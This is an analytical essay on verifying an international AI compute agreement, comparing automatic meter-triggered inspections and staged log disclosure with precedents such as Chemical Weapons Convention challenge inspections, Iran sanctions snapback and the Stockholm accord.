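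The change matters most for governments that would rather not take sides. Suppose that 28 of the 49 voting members want to inspect A's site, 8 are against and 13 abstain. A request for an inspection would fall two votes short. If the inspection were already under way, it would continue, because stopping it takes 26 votes and only 8 members are against. Governments that trade with both A and B have good reason to abstain, so the choice of default could well decide the case.

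The negotiators set different defaults for different steps. An inspection continues without a vote, but drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a majority in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two-thirds of the Council vote to carry on. A and B could make similar distinctions. For instance, a reading could trigger the handover of workload logs, while anything that exposes model weights could need further approval.

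Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a site chosen because of a doubt about compliance) goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under that rule, B would still have to accuse A to start an inspection of A's data centre, but A would need 31 governments to vote against it to stop it.

In 2011, the European Union adopted a similar default for fines on governments. If EU finance ministers decide that a euro-area country has not taken effective action to correct an excessive deficit, the European Commission recommends a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of annual national output. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. This makes it harder for governments to spare one another through bargaining.

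The first real test came in July 2016, when the ministers decided that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. A full fine for Spain would have been about €2 billion, but the rules allowed the Commission to recommend a smaller fine or none if the country gave reasons. Both countries did, and on 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling the fines. The ministers accepted this in August.

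The default worked as written, but nobody paid anything. It protected whatever the Commission recommended, so the decision moved from the ministers to the Commission, which was also open to political pressure. One case about budgets is limited evidence for arms control, but the same weakness would exist there. If the head of the monitoring body could excuse A from handing over its logs, A would lobby that person. Removing that discretion also has a drawback, because an honest site with a faulty meter would have to go through the whole procedure.

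### Snapback, 2015 to 2026

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. This was a problem for the governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which gave Iran relief from UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme and rigorous inspections. If Iran cheated, Russia or China, for example, could veto new sanctions.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, any participating state could start the return of UN sanctions by notifying the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025). The old sanctions returned unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member that gave notice could veto that resolution and so ensure that the sanctions returned.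 Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto.

The United States was the first to try to use snapback, in 2020, to keep a UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring. President Trump had taken the country out of the deal in 2018, and the Council's president replied that the United States could not use snapback because it was no longer a "participant". The procedure was veto-proof, but it had a weak point because someone first had to decide who was entitled to use it.

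France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. By Davenport's account, Iran had been violating the deal since 2019, and after Israeli and US strikes in June 2025 it had also suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The option of snapback would expire on 18 October, and the Europeans offered to extend it by six months if Iran resumed negotiations and addressed the most immediate concerns about the transparency of its programme. No agreement followed. The Council failed to adopt a South Korean draft on continuing the relief, and then a Russian and Chinese draft that would have allowed more time. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

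Iran, Russia and China say that the UN sanctions on Iran did not return. Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, sets out their three main arguments. Two of these are that the Europeans did not negotiate in good faith, and that they could not rely on a deal whose benefits they had failed to deliver to Iran. International courts have been wary of the second kind of argument.

The third argument matters most to anyone drafting a trigger. Russia, China and Iran hold that the Europeans had to complete the nuclear deal's own dispute procedure before giving notice. The resolution describes only the notice and the 30 days, but the deal, which is annexed to it, sends a complaint to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers, then to an advisory board and then back to the commission. This takes 50 days if each stage uses all its time. The Europeans had started the procedure in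 2020, but according to Sedehi the commission never met. They had made the same argument against Iran when it cut back its commitments without completing the procedure.

The dispute has continued, and Russia and China have used it to hold up enforcement. A committee of all Security Council members is supposed to monitor the sanctions, but it works by consensus, so any member can block a decision or even an agenda. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, and the next day Russia and China opposed a push to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later eleven members voted for a US draft resolution to extend the mandate of the committee's panel of experts, but Russia and China vetoed it.

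According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), the committee still had no chair more than nine months into the year, and diplomats said Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel. Britain maintained that the sanctions were in force and binding on every state, but their effect is doubtful. Davenport had expected little economic impact because US sanctions had already ended most trade with Iran, and the Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) reported that Tehran saw the UN measures as mostly "psychological".

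Snapback worked on the point that worried its designers, because two permanent members opposed the return of sanctions but could not veto it. They could still obstruct the committee and the panel, which needed their cooperation, and refuse to enforce the sanctions themselves. An inspection needs cooperation from fewer parties than worldwide sanctions do, but A and B should still agree on inspectors, visas and a budget when they sign, so that A cannot delay them later.

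Snapback is much weaker evidence for triggers that start from a reading. It began with an accusation, which three governments made only when the option was about to expire, although they believed Iran had been in breach for six years. Snapback removed the veto, but governments were still reluctant to accuse. At A's data centre, B would still have to decide whether 28 megawatts were worth a public quarrel. If B gave notice after seven days, a 30-day clock would end on day 37, more than three weeks after the training run had finished. A and B could shorten the clock to two days. They would also need to state that it runs whether or not anyone has used the other dispute procedures.

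### A council of two

In an agreement between only two states, if an inspection needs both votes, the accused state can always block it. If stopping an inspection needs both votes, the accuser can always force one. A rule like the test ban treaty's, under which neither state may vote, would leave nobody to decide.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people, has published the most detailed draft treaty on the subject. The treaty exists in two versions with different decision rules. One is an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article III of that version gives a new agency a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, each with one vote and no veto. Article X lets a majority of the council approve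 a challenge inspection. Neither article requires the accused state to abstain, but with one vote in 15 it could not block the inspection alone.

The other version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November. Its council begins with two members, the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. Either country could therefore block the other's request to inspect its sites. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* keeps this arrangement and describes the council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two countries.

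The other terms are the same in both versions. Once the council approves an inspection, the inspected state must give access within 24 hours. Inspectors may make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. In the two-member version, the limit of 20 adds little protection for the United States or China, since each can already block inspections of its own territory, but it does protect the other parties, which have no vote. The requirement to approve inspectors gives an accused state another way to delay, unless it has approved enough of them before the dispute begins.

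Scher and colleagues chose the small council because they think it reflects where power lies, and because fewer governments have to agree to change the rules. The United States and China would also probably be less willing to join an agreement in which eight other countries could send inspectors into their most valuable data centres. But under the small council, the two countries whose cheating would matter most are the only ones that can prevent their own inspection.

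The veto matters less for a declared site like A's. The draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, so they could look into the missing 28 megawatts without a challenge inspection. The veto matters most for a suspected secret site, which no inspector has entered.

The draft also uses the veto in the opposite direction. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have both approved it in writing. Disagreement therefore delays the run and disadvantages the state that wants to train the model, whereas disagreement over a challenge inspection disadvantages the suspicious state.

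The technical body's director can tighten a limit on training at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The draft also gives each member a veto over the technical body, so either government could apparently end the change early. A similar provisional rule would be a sensible compromise for inspections if the accused state could not veto it.

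Under the draft, when one state raises a concern about another, the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. The equivalent limit for an answer in the Chemical Weapons Convention is ten days, but the notes to the draft's online version at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledge that even five may be too long. That worry is justified. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and 20,000 hidden chips would reach that total in 28 hours, so the run could be over before the other state had to acknowledge the concern. This timetable may be enough to work out what happened, but preventing the run would depend on the inspectors and monitoring already in place.

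### Letting a reading start the step

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026), an article from Uppsala University, recommends a new international AI inspectorate with a right of challenge that anomalies in computing would trigger automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The right of challenge is the last of three layers. The first is a monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus any data companies volunteered. The second is on-site inspection, which would follow anomalies, state requests, or a routine schedule for the largest facilities.

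One argument for automatic triggers is that formal challenge inspections have gone unused when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. A government that asks to inspect a great power's ally risks retaliation from both, and it may expect the patron to gather enough votes to defeat the request. It therefore says nothing, and appears satisfied that the ally is complying. A computer that compares meter readings with a threshold isn't subject to this pressure, because it has no trade or alliances to protect.

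The article's data are less helpful on this point than they first appear. The researchers explored a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015, during a two-day event with about 60 participants. They found that states inspect one another directly in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases. Inspectors from an international organisation appear in 47.4 per cent of the multilateral cases and 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones. Those organisations also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect one another.

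These figures cover who inspects and with what tools, but not how often governments considered a challenge, whom they suspected, or why they held back. The article gives no figures to support its claim about patrons, though the researchers say they have also looked at challenge inspections and are continuing that work.

Some challenges may also have gone unused because states settled their disputes quietly. Chalmers and Wingo, who studied disputes under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, argue that governments find it easier to build confidence behind the scenes than to resolve concerns in a public forum, which others can misuse. An automatic trigger would help in cases where fear kept governments silent, but it could turn some of the quiet settlements into formal procedures.

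The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran gives mixed support to the idea that powerful patrons protect a state from enforcement. Three governments accused Iran even though it had two powerful defenders, but those defenders made the restored sanctions much less effective. A trigger that needs no accuser would not prevent this, because patrons could still obstruct the steps that follow.

In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power and would need no patron. Nearly all the precedents lacked an international inspectorate. If this agreement lacked one too, the readings would go to the rival's staff, and a trigger would again look much like an accusation unless the two sides had agreed exactly how to calculate it.

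The Uppsala article begins with a bilateral example that needed no trigger, because the inspectors were already on site and nobody had to decide whether to send them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

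Where inspectors are not already on site, the clause between A and B leaves the decision less open to politics than any of the other rules do, because nobody has to make an accusation or hold a vote. But people still have to maintain the meters, work out how much power the declared work should use and tell A that the time is up. If the head of the monitoring body must certify the result, the governments that appoint and can dismiss that person have some influence over it.

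The staff may be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The simplest protection is for the sealed meters to send the same raw data to both governments and for both to run the same agreed calculation. The test ban organisation already sends its readings to all its members in raw and processed form. If the result were above the line, the duty would start. A could still refuse access outright, but it could not delay access merely by objecting to the calculation.

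A and B would also need a way to end the inspections. They have no council to vote on it, and if B alone decided, its inspectors might never leave. The agreement could end access when B accepts the explanation or after a fixed number of days, whichever comes first, unless the inspectors have found something that counts as a new trigger.

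## Automatic inspection

State A's workload logs may not establish what the extra 28 megawatts were used for. A controls the software that writes the logs, and would have a strong reason to falsify them if it had hidden a training run. The clause would then require A to admit inspectors, who can distinguish between explanations that produce the same power reading. If the meter is faulty, a second meter will give a different reading. If the operator is giving up throughput to answer customers faster, inspectors will find the chips processing queries in small batches. If a university is running a climate simulation, they can confirm it from the code. They can also find out whether a hidden run is using the 50,000 declared chips or extra ones elsewhere in the building, since a draw of 63 megawatts is consistent with either.

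### The first hours at a data centre

Inspectors would start by securing the site so that no evidence could leave it. Scher and Thiergart expect existing fences and cameras to be enough to stop anyone removing chips unnoticed, provided that both sides can watch them. Files are harder to contain. The weights of a large model may take up terabytes, but a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and, according to Baker and colleagues, costs $90. A could also send the weights over the network, so inspectors would have to watch the cables as well as the gates. They could not cut the cables, because the site serves customers, but they could cap outgoing traffic at the volume needed to answer customers.

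Counting the chips is slow but simple. At eight chips to a server, the site has 6,250 servers. If each takes half a minute to check, four inspectors working separately would need 13 hours. This check relies on the labels, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could get round basic serial numbers, so the inspectors should also open some servers at random. They would also need to look for rooms not on the plans. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to rule out hidden rooms and piping.

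Preserving the logs is the most urgent job, and the duty to keep them should begin before any alarm. A chemical plant may leave traces in the soil and waste water around it, but a state can stop a training run and delete its files within minutes. To protect customers' privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could store data for only a short time, perhaps days. With a seven-day trigger, a site that kept five days of records would already have lost the start of the run. Keeping a month of records would be safer and still cheap, since by their rough estimate storage adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing the data. The site could also send the monitoring body a daily cryptographic hash of its logs, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the state could not rewrite last week's log after the alarm without detection.

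Inspectors would then choose parts of the log at random and re-run them. Suppose A has covered the hidden run with invented customer queries. The fake entries would account for 20,000 of the 45,000 busy chips, or 44 per cent of the logged work. If a re-run always exposes a fake, the chance that ten randomly chosen segments all turn out to be genuine is

(1 − 0.44)¹⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

Hiding a run on 5,000 chips, which only the energy trigger would catch, would require faking a sixth of the log. Re-running ten random segments would miss the fakes 16 per cent of the time, and re-running 25 would miss them about 1 per cent of the time. If each segment covers an hour's work by 128 chips, a separate cluster of 128 similar chips could re-run all 25 in about a day.

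Real tests would do worse because a developer can design work to fool a re-run. The states would still have to build a cluster that both trust.

The table gives the readiness of each task, using Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates where they made one.

| Task | What it can settle | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the exits and cables | Whether chips or files leave after the alarm | Fences and cameras exist; up to two years for joint monitoring |
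| Count the chips | Whether A has undeclared hardware on site | Possible by hand now; one to three years for secure chip identities |
| Preserve the logs | What the chips did before the alarm | Under a year for a register of detailed training records |
| Sample the workloads | Which logged work to check | Possible now, if the logs exist |
| Re-run the sample on trusted machines | Whether the logged work is real | A proposal; one to five years |

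Inspectors who arrived at A's data centre today could find undeclared chips, but would struggle to prove what the declared ones had been used for. Scher and Thiergart think a government that made it a priority could have minimal versions of many of these methods within months.

### The chemical weapons procedure

The challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best-developed precedent for short-notice access to a site that holds many secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, would carry out the inspection. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not that member has declared it.

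A request for a challenge inspection goes to both the OPCW's Executive Council and its director-general. It must give the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation, and the information behind the suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no standard of proof. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports the discussions of 28 experts, who noted that a mere concern is enough and that the accuser need not reveal its sources.

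The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote, with neither the accuser nor the accused taking part. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Preparations for the inspection continue in the meantime.

The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The accuser can withhold it until then to preserve some surprise.

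National law can add another step. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, give a private site four hours to consent to an inspection. If it refuses, the government seeks a criminal warrant. Tucker adds that if a site has several owners and all refuse, the government would need a warrant for each. At a data centre, one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the model, and a judge might have to decide whether a meter reading justifies a search. A and B could avoid this by making consent to inspection a condition of operating a large data centre.

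After the inspectors land, most of the delay comes from settling the perimeter, the boundary of the area they may inspect. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable from Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex. The accused state has 24 hours to accept the perimeter in the inspection request or propose a wider one. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their landing, and the two sides may then negotiate the perimeter for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the accused state's proposal stands. The accused state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing.

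In the meantime, within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the accused state must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Once the inspectors reach the site, they watch the exits themselves and may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. Tucker's experts pointed out that staff could drive away with incriminating documents. Staff at a data centre could remove a copy of the model in the same way.

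For an undeclared site, the wait from notice to entry could be five days. For most declared sites it is at most 39 hours, made up of 12 hours' notice, 24 to reach the perimeter and three for a briefing. If A started a hidden run on 20,000 chips and the trigger went off after seven days, inspectors would enter about three days before the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP on the faster timetable, and about seven hours after on the slower one. Both figures assume the inspectors land as soon as the notice period ends, which would be optimistic, since the OPCW has no aircraft and its inspectors usually fly on commercial airlines.

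A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may last 84 consecutive hours, unless the accused state agrees to extend it. The OPCW estimated that its chemists could analyse no more than about seven samples on site in that time. In the same period, inspectors of AI development could complete 25 re-runs if the trusted cluster were ready and the logs were in order.

The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and may ask for changes, and the OPCW circulates the final version to all members. The report gives the facts and assesses how far the accused state cooperated, but the Council decides whether anyone has broken the Convention. The Council also considers whether the request was within the Convention's scope and whether the accuser abused the right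 to make it. If there was abuse, the Council examines whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

That is a mild deterrent, because the accused has already had to open its site by then. With an automatic trigger, there would be no accuser to charge, so A and B would need another way to cover the cost of a false alarm.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Under the Convention's managed access rules, the accused state may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also let inspectors enter only a random selection of buildings or rooms and, in exceptional cases, admit a single inspector to a particular area. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. Tucker reports that British officials who ran trial inspections at their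 own government's sites concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

This list would need changing for a data centre. Logging off the computers protects a chemical company's secrets without hiding its chemicals, but A's computers are what the inspectors have come to examine.

Random selection works better in data centers than at most chemical plants. In the fictional inspection that Tucker's experts discussed, the accused offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by lot. If only one room held the evidence, the inspectors would have a two-in-three chance of missing it. Some of the experts objected that random selection is better suited to spaces that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Racks of identical servers fit that description, and a large training run would occupy many of them, so a random sample would be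 more likely to include one.

The most promising protection is to limit how much information leaves the site. Baker and colleagues propose tests that examine A's code and data on trusted machines and output only whether A has complied. If the answer is unclear, the tests could release a little more, but a few kilobytes may be enough to leak an algorithm, and terabytes could hold an entire model. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first increasing the rate of random sampling, then the detail of the tests' output, then the number of people who may see A's declarations. As a last resort, the other side's inspectors would read A's code, which would breach its confidentiality.

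The OPCW has used a similar technique. Its chemical analysers run software that hides part of the result, and at the strictest of five settings it gives only a yes or no. Tucker's experts complained that the chemist then can't tell whether the match is exact, or even whether the machine is working. They preferred to do the full analysis with the accused state's officials in the room. That is less attractive for A and B, because an inspector who has seen a new training method can remember it. A better check would be to include some workloads whose correct answers both sides already know.

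Under the Convention, the inspectors and the accused state negotiate access to each sensitive place during the inspection, which causes the delay that A and B want to avoid. For some declared sites, the OPCW and the government agree on the terms beforehand. A similar agreement for A's data centre could specify the rooms, the tests and the number of bytes that each test may release.

### Why no one has asked for an inspection

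No state had requested a challenge inspection by August 2002, more than five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and none appears to have done so by late 2026. The OPCW still reports to its Council on whether it could carry one out, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

Governments have had grounds to request a challenge inspection of Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a law journal article, cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government.

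One explanation is that governments fear requesting an inspection that finds no violation. Tucker's experts thought that a guilty state would almost certainly refuse entry rather than let inspectors find filled munitions, because refusing would do it less political damage. The accuser could therefore hope for suspicious discrepancies at best, and the accused would present anything less as proof of innocence. The experts also thought that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more people expect the first inspection to expose a clear violation, which makes governments even more reluctant to request one.

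Governments may also fear retaliation. An accuser could face a challenge inspection of its own military or industrial sites in return, and it might have to expose intelligence sources to make its case. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a version of this argument about suspects with powerful patrons.

A third possibility is that states have easier options. Under Article IX, a state can ask another for an explanation. Many governments would be insulted by a challenge if they hadn't been asked privately first, according to Tucker, although asking first also gives a cheat time to remove evidence. States can also invite inspectors. According to the OPCW (2026), its staff visited a Syrian military base in January 2026 by arrangement with the new government, after the two sides had postponed the visit for security reasons.

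Those routes depend on consent, however, and fail when a government does not want to cooperate. After the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Russia invited the OPCW's inspectors but set stricter conditions than other countries had, and the visit did not take place, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*. Britain was still seeking other remedies in November 2026, when it accused Russia of using chemical agents in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

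Syria is strong evidence against the most favorable explanation for the lack of challenge inspections, that the threat of one deters cheating. In May 2026, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that the former president, Bashar al-Assad, had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. The threat of a challenge inspection had not stopped him from keeping the weapons or using chemicals on his opponents. It may have deterred other governments, but we can't tell from the lack of inspections whether states complied or whether those who suspected cheating were afraid to accuse them.

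An automatic trigger would deal best with the fear of retaliation, because A would have no accuser to punish and B would not have to expose a source.

Automatic inspection would reduce, but not remove, the fear that inspectors will find no violation. No leader would have staked a reputation on finding one, but after several inspections that found nothing, A could argue that the threshold was too low or the calculation wrong, and B's officials would still have to defend the trigger.

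Simpler ways to resolve the concern would remain open, and the trigger should make them work better. During the seven days before the clause takes effect, A could call B and explain the 28 megawatts, but inspectors would still come unless its explanation was convincing. The trigger should also improve deterrence, because a party that cheated could no longer count on its rival's reluctance to speak up.

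Automatic inspection works only where there is something to measure. Challenge inspections exist mainly for undeclared sites, and a secret data centre would have no sealed meter. The evidence would be a satellite image or an informant's report, and someone would have to decide whether it was good enough. B would still need a right to challenge such sites, and would have the same reasons to hesitate before using it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, B would also need A's vote if the two were the United States and China.

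### How inspections become ordinary

An inspection can carry a stigma even if no one makes an accusation. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, points out that a challenge inspection implies suspicion because it is based on doubts about compliance. An automatic inspection would be based on an anomaly instead, but newspapers might treat the two alike.

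It might help if the inspectors came from an international body. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), using what appears to be the same treaty database as Andersson Sundén and colleagues, found that such bodies conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications but account for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. They take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. But the OPCW has plenty of credibility, and its challenge procedure has still gone unused.

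Comparing how often states use different kinds of inspection is more informative.

| Inspection | What starts it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, routine | The OPCW's programme for declared sites | Hundreds by 2002 |
| Chemical weapons, challenge | Another state's accusation | Apparently none |
| Stockholm accord | Another state's request, within a yearly quota | Regular from the first year |
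| IAEA special inspection | The agency's judgement that it lacks enough information | Very rare |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | The agency's choice of site, usually with 24 hours' notice | Scores in a typical year |

The Stockholm accord is the most encouraging case, because it worked between rivals. In September 1986, 35 states, including the members of both Cold War alliances, agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe at least 42 days ahead and to let one another check compliance. A state had to answer a request for an inspection within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to finish. A state could not refuse an inspection, but it did not have to accept more than three a year, or more than one a year from the same country.

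Under the accord's challenge procedure, a state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection but had to state its reasons. In practice, governments did not treat a request as a grave charge. The United States carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, less than eight months after the rules took effect. It caused no crisis, and both alliances went on to carry out other inspections.

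Early use and the quota probably helped. The states had no time to build up expectations about the first inspection, and a government that knew it would receive up to three a year had less reason to take each one as an insult. But relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving quickly, and soldiers on an exercise are mostly outdoors, where there is less to hide than in a laboratory or a data centre.

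Under its standard safeguards agreements, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it considers its information inadequate. Romania's new government invited one in 1992. In 1993 the agency asked North Korea for access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Special inspections have since come to look like an extreme measure.

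The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more routine access. In states that have accepted it, they may visit any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material or activity, even if they suspect nothing. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site for another inspection. They may visit some other places only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and must usually give the state a chance to explain it first. The state may use managed access to protect commercial secrets, as long as the agency can still do the necessary checks. A and B could adopt both notice periods for their declared data centres.

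Someone chose to carry out each of the Stockholm inspections and the IAEA's visits. No automatic trigger, such as a meter reading, obliged states to admit the inspectors. The inspections lost most of their stigma because they were frequent, expected and spread across many states, so routine use seems to matter more than automaticity. The chemical weapons record supports this, since the organisation responsible for challenge inspections also routinely inspects declared plants without scandal. Tucker's experts reached much the same view and thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the Convention, but they did not see how to persuade governments to start.

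Automatic triggers could solve that last problem, because no government would have to be brave enough to request the first inspection. If the threshold is so high that it is crossed only once in ten years, however, the first inspection will still look like a scandal. A lower threshold would make inspections more routine, but would also cause more false alarms.

A and B could get the same effect by adding random visits. If triggers led to two inspections a year across all declared sites and random selection led to ten, there would be only a one in six chance that a trigger had caused any visit an outsider saw. The two governments would know the reason for each visit, but neither would have to defend it in public. The inspectors would also get regular practice and learn what a normal data centre looks like.

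Regular visits cost money every year, and governments don't always pay. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation might have to cut core activities because states, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Tucker noted in 2002 that the OPCW's budget set nothing aside for challenge inspections. Agreeing on a budget at signing would therefore not be enough. A and B should pay for the first few years in advance.

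## Automatic disclosure

Inspections are expensive and intrusive, so the clause between A and B first gives A a chance to explain itself on paper. Once the site has been above the threshold for seven days, A must send its workload logs to the monitoring body. For this duty to work, the agreement has to name the data, set a deadline and state what happens if nothing arrives. If the text asks only for "relevant information", A can send something uninformative. Without a deadline, A can keep postponing. The consequence matters most, because if nothing happens when A stays silent, B will have to argue about what the silence means.

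### Three steps for A's data centre

Complete logs would show what A's engineers are working on, and A might prefer a long dispute to handing them over. The agreement could instead require A to disclose a little at a time, and only until it has accounted for the 28 megawatts.

The first step is a written explanation, due 24 hours after the trigger. A fills in a standard form listing the jobs that ran during the seven days, how many chips each used, how much power each should have drawn, and any repairs to the meters or the cooling plant. If A reports that demand has grown, it has to say by how much and on which chips. From the form, B would learn roughly how busy the site is and how efficiently it runs. That information is commercially useful, and B could also use it to estimate roughly how much capacity A could divert to other work in a crisis.

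The second step, due after 48 hours, uses logs that A has sealed in advance, fixing their contents without showing them to anyone. The daily hash, or fingerprint, that the site sends the monitoring body already fixes the log, but a better version would let A open part of it and keep the rest closed. Each day the site divides its log into 9,384 segments, one for each hour of work by each of its 391 groups of 128 chips. Before hashing each segment, software adds a random number to it so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. It then hashes the segment hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains for the whole day. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

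A sends only the last fingerprint. To disclose one segment later, it hands over the segment, its random number and 14 of the intermediate fingerprints, which take up less than half a kilobyte. Anyone can then recompute the day's fingerprint and check whether it matches the one A sent, without seeing the other 9,383 segments.

After the alarm, A would open a summary, sealed in the same way, of the chip-hours that each type of work used. If it accounts for only 25,000 busy chips, the gap remains and inspectors come. If it accounts for 45,000, the log could still be false, since a matching fingerprint proves only that A has not changed it since sealing it. But to cheat this way, A would have had to invent 480,000 chip-hours of plausible work every day before it knew there would be an alarm. B would also learn from the summary how A divides its chips between kinds of work, and how that changes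 over the week.

The third step is a neutral re-run, due after 96 hours, on a small cluster that both states trust. Each state seals a random number beforehand. They then reveal the numbers together, and the sum determines which segments are re-run, so neither state can control the choice. The cluster re-runs the segments, compares the results and reports only yes or no on whether the logged work accounts for the power, within the agreed margin. It then erases everything. If the cluster is in A's territory, behind locks that the two states can only open together, A's model never leaves the country.

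A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals almost nothing by itself. If B could repeatedly ask whether A's largest training run exceeded a figure of B's choosing, each answer could halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. The agreement should therefore fix the question and limit how often the cluster returns an answer.

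| Step | Due after the trigger | What B could learn beyond compliance | If A misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 24 hours | How busy and efficient the site is | A must open the sealed summary at once |
| Sealed logs | 48 hours | How A divides its chips between kinds of work | Inspectors come |
| Neutral re-run | 96 hours | Almost nothing, if the cluster is secure | Inspectors come |

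The last deadline falls on day 11, about 17 hours before a hidden run on 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. That margin is uncomfortably short, so A should probably have to start preparing the re-run while it is still filling in the form.

The form and the fingerprints need no new technology, but the re-run needs the trusted cluster. Until the states build it, A and B would have to send inspectors whenever the second step left doubts.

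### The Vienna Document in February 2022

Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) must explain unusual and unscheduled activity by their forces outside their normal peacetime locations if another member asks. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), the concerned state sends a request stating the cause of its concern, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. If the answer does not satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. A further step involves all OSCE members.

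Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, invoked the procedure on 11 February 2022 over Russian forces near the border and in occupied Crimea. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he asked for the purpose, exact location and end date of the forces' activities, and for the number, names, commanders and equipment of the units.

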